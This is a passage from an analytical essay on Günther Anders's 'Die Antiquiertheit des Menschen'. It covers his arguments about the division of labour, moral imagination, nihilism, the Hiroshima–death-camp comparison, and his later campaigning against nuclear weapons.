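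His other main cause is the way people work. Like the busy people of the Beckett essay, an employee in a large firm neither sets nor sees the purpose of what he does. The firm expects him to work conscientiously but not to judge its products by his conscience. People would think him a fool if he resigned because the product was immoral. Anders calls such employees "medial", meaning that they participate rather than simply act or obey. Their work never reaches a goal of its own and stops only when the siren ends the shift. Anders concludes that they have no real relation to the future and so cannot conceive of its end. This last step is weak, since people who do repetitive work still save money and worry about their children.

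The division of labour explains more convincingly how a nuclear war could begin without anyone feeling responsible. So many people would each take a small step that nobody would have "done" it. Anders quotes a proverb from Molussia, a country he invented: "Dirt divided by a thousand is clean."

### Training the moral imagination

Anders proposes training the moral imagination, which means deliberately widening what one can picture and feel until it matches what one can do. He recommends "moral stretching exercises" but says he can describe only the moment before they begin, when a person tells himself what he has not yet managed to imagine and calls on his lazy feelings to respond. The exercises should also extend people's sense of time, because what we do now can affect the year 2500, even though that year seems to be none of our business. He cites another Molussian saying, that people should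 greet the unborn as neighbours.

Anders admits that this resembles the forced adaptation he condemned as human engineering in the first essay, but he says his exercises should help people regain control of their devices rather than conform to them. He does not know whether feeling can be stretched. He considers the situation hopeless if it cannot, but thinks a moralist must at least try the exercises on himself.

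In an appendix, Anders gives evidence that people can expand their capacity to feel. He argues that feelings have a history, although nobody has written it, and that every new religion and many works of art have created new feelings. Someone listening to a Bruckner symphony takes in something far larger than everyday life. Since a human being composed it, Anders regards the symphony as a device people use to enlarge their own souls. He also cites Nazi propaganda, which manufactured feelings on a huge scale so that people would accept the terror more easily, or even with enthusiasm.

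These examples show that people can change feelings on purpose, but neither shows an individual enlarging his own feelings by calling on them. The listener in the concert hall feels something vast, but not for anyone in particular, and may leave no more able to mourn a hundred strangers than before. The propaganda needed a party, a state and a radio network, and it made people less sensitive to victims. It is also doubtful that grief in proportion to a hundred thousand deaths would help, because anyone who felt it might be unable to do anything else.

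An endnote suggests a more modest method. Anders prints a poem to Kuboyama, the dead fisherman, that mentions his parents' graves, the wife waiting on the beach and the children running to meet him. With it, Anders asks readers to feel for one man, which by his own figures they can do. They can then reason from that man to the others.

The essay's final proposal is that individuals publicly swear never to work on anything connected, however indirectly, with making, testing or using the bomb. This proposal does not depend on stretched feelings. In Anders's plan, others would follow, until those who refused the oath looked like strikebreakers in humanity's struggle to survive.

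### The bomb and nihilism

Anders traces nihilism back to nineteenth-century Russians who had grown up in a religious world and suddenly encountered natural science. They learned that "all is one", meaning that everything is nature, but the same words can also mean that it is all the same, so nothing is forbidden and the world might as well not exist. The present owners of the bomb can destroy the world, which the early nihilists longed to do but could not, though most of these owners are friendly people without any such longing.

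Anders still calls the bomb's owners nihilists. The bomb would contaminate people, books and forests alike, as if they were all mere matter, and he holds that whoever owns a thing also owns its "maxim", or principle of action. From this he derives a new version of Kant's categorical imperative, under which people should have only things whose maxims could become maxims of their own action. Strictly speaking, only people have maxims. The rule still makes sense if it requires owners to ask what using a device would commit them to, but calling them nihilists then describes what the weapon would do much more than what they believe.

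Anders also thinks nihilism has spread to the people under threat. On a train in 1952 he heard a German ask why the Americans shouldn't drop the bomb, since neither the Russians nor anyone else existed for any purpose. A moment later the man argued the reverse, that people were worth nothing now that the bomb existed. He used each claim to prove the other, and nobody in the compartment objected.

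### Hiroshima and the death camps

In an endnote Anders calls the mass killings at Hiroshima and Nagasaki "twin events" of Hitler's organised exterminations. He acknowledges that the Americans hurried to build the bomb largely to forestall Hitler, but says that the preventive had caught the enemy's disease. In the main text he connects the bombings and the exterminations through the division of labour. Defendants in the trials for crimes against humanity were often hurt and bewildered at being held personally responsible, because they had only taken part. Anders writes that the employee in a death camp had not "acted" but worked. He had behaved as firms everywhere train people to behave, so Anders sees no obstacle to a repetition.

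This helps to explain how people who drew up timetables or delivered supplies could contribute to mass murder without thinking of themselves as murderers, and the same could apply to workers in a bomb factory. Morat reads Anders's phrase about the "horrifying harmlessness of the horrifying" as anticipating the "banality of evil", which Hannah Arendt, Anders's first wife, later wrote about. Anders's phrase did not cause the outrage that Arendt's did.

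Morat objects that the account fits desk perpetrators such as Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportations, but neglects those who killed at close range. The objection is serious, since German units and their helpers shot well over a million Jews, often at the edge of open pits. These men saw their victims and could not have failed to imagine what they were doing. Hatred, obedience, greed and pressure from comrades explain more here than any gap between making and imagining. Anders also takes the defendants' bewilderment as sincere, although "I only took part" is an obvious thing for an accused man to say. The German on the train had spoken openly the evening before about his "experiences" in Poland. Anders put the word in quotation marks, which suggests that the man knew very well what he had done.

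The two events also differed in purpose, since the Nazis meant to exterminate a people and the Americans bombed two cities to win a war. Anders argues that for deeds of this size only the effect counts, whatever the doer intended. That may serve as a rule for condemning such acts, but it cannot explain why people commit them.

In the Germany of 1956, readers could have used the comparison between Hiroshima and the camps to excuse themselves. If Hiroshima was a twin of the camps, the victors were no better, and if every large firm produces people like the perpetrators, nobody in particular is guilty. Anders rejects the second excuse. He says that nothing could be further from him than understanding in order to forgive, since only pure chance had kept these men from killing him too. He also rejects talk of the "suicide of humanity" because it gives those actually responsible a splendid alibi.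 He does not guard against the first excuse, and the word "twin" invites it. Even the image of the camps as factories can hide the perpetrators. Morat refers to the historian Alf Lüdtke, who argued in 1996 that speaking of "death factories" is also a way of keeping silent.

### From the book to the movement

After 1956 Anders put much of his energy into the campaign he had called for. Morat counts him, with the journalist Robert Jungk, among the leading activists of "Kampf dem Atomtod" ("Fight Atomic Death"), the West German movement against nuclear weapons. In 1958 he travelled to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He then exchanged letters with Claude Eatherly, known as the "Hiroshima pilot", who had flown the weather plane ahead of the bomber. Eatherly later suffered from what Anders understood as remorse. The letters appeared in 1961 and became a bestseller.

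Anders presented Eatherly as the repentant opposite of Eichmann. The American journalist William Bradford Huie later disputed much of this story. If Eatherly's remorse was real, it counts against the essay's gloomier claims, which imply that a participant who had only reported on the weather would feel no remorse.

The second volume of *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* did not appear until 1980. Morat reports that Anders explained the delay in its preface by saying that after writing about the nuclear threat, he had felt obliged to join the fight against it. He had published a collection of his writings on the bomb in 1972. Dries and Walker write in *Endzeitstimmungsbild* (2023) that it came at a bad time, because the first anti-nuclear movement had faded and the Vietnam War had taken over public attention. The writer Jean Améry nevertheless praised Anders in a review as the most lucid critic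 of the technical world. In the collection, Anders also revises his 1956 proposal. He now considers an individual strike pointless and puts his hope in many different political initiatives.

Anders found a larger audience when NATO's plan to station new missiles in Europe revived the peace movement. The collection was reissued under a new title in 1981, and one reviewer reported that thousands had read his theses at that year's Protestant church congress in Hamburg. He lost much of his audience's goodwill in December 1986, when he called for violence against the nuclear lobby. Dries and Walker write that even close companions no longer understood him.

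The philosopher Hans Jonas, a friend of Anders from their student days in Marburg, published *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* (*The Imperative of Responsibility*) in 1979. Both men asked how humanity could survive its own technology and extended responsibility to people not yet born. But Morat explains that Jonas rejected Anders's pessimistic determinism and set out an ethics for technological civilisation. The contrast is fair, although Anders was less of a determinist in 1956 than his tone suggests, since an oath of refusal makes sense only if people can still decide otherwise.

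*Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* became one of Anders's most successful books, but he remained an outsider among academic philosophers. He neither could nor wanted to return to a university, Morat writes, and his moral rigour made him unpopular in politics too. His warnings also lost force with each year that passed without the catastrophe. Anders had tried to prevent this by insisting that the danger is only ever postponed, which also means that no number of peaceful years could prove him wrong.

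Scholars have paid Anders more attention since the founding of an international Günther Anders society in 2012. A collection of essays on his life and work followed in 2014, and Dries published a book about him in 2023. But Dries and Walker write that his political work against the bomb remains largely unexplored.
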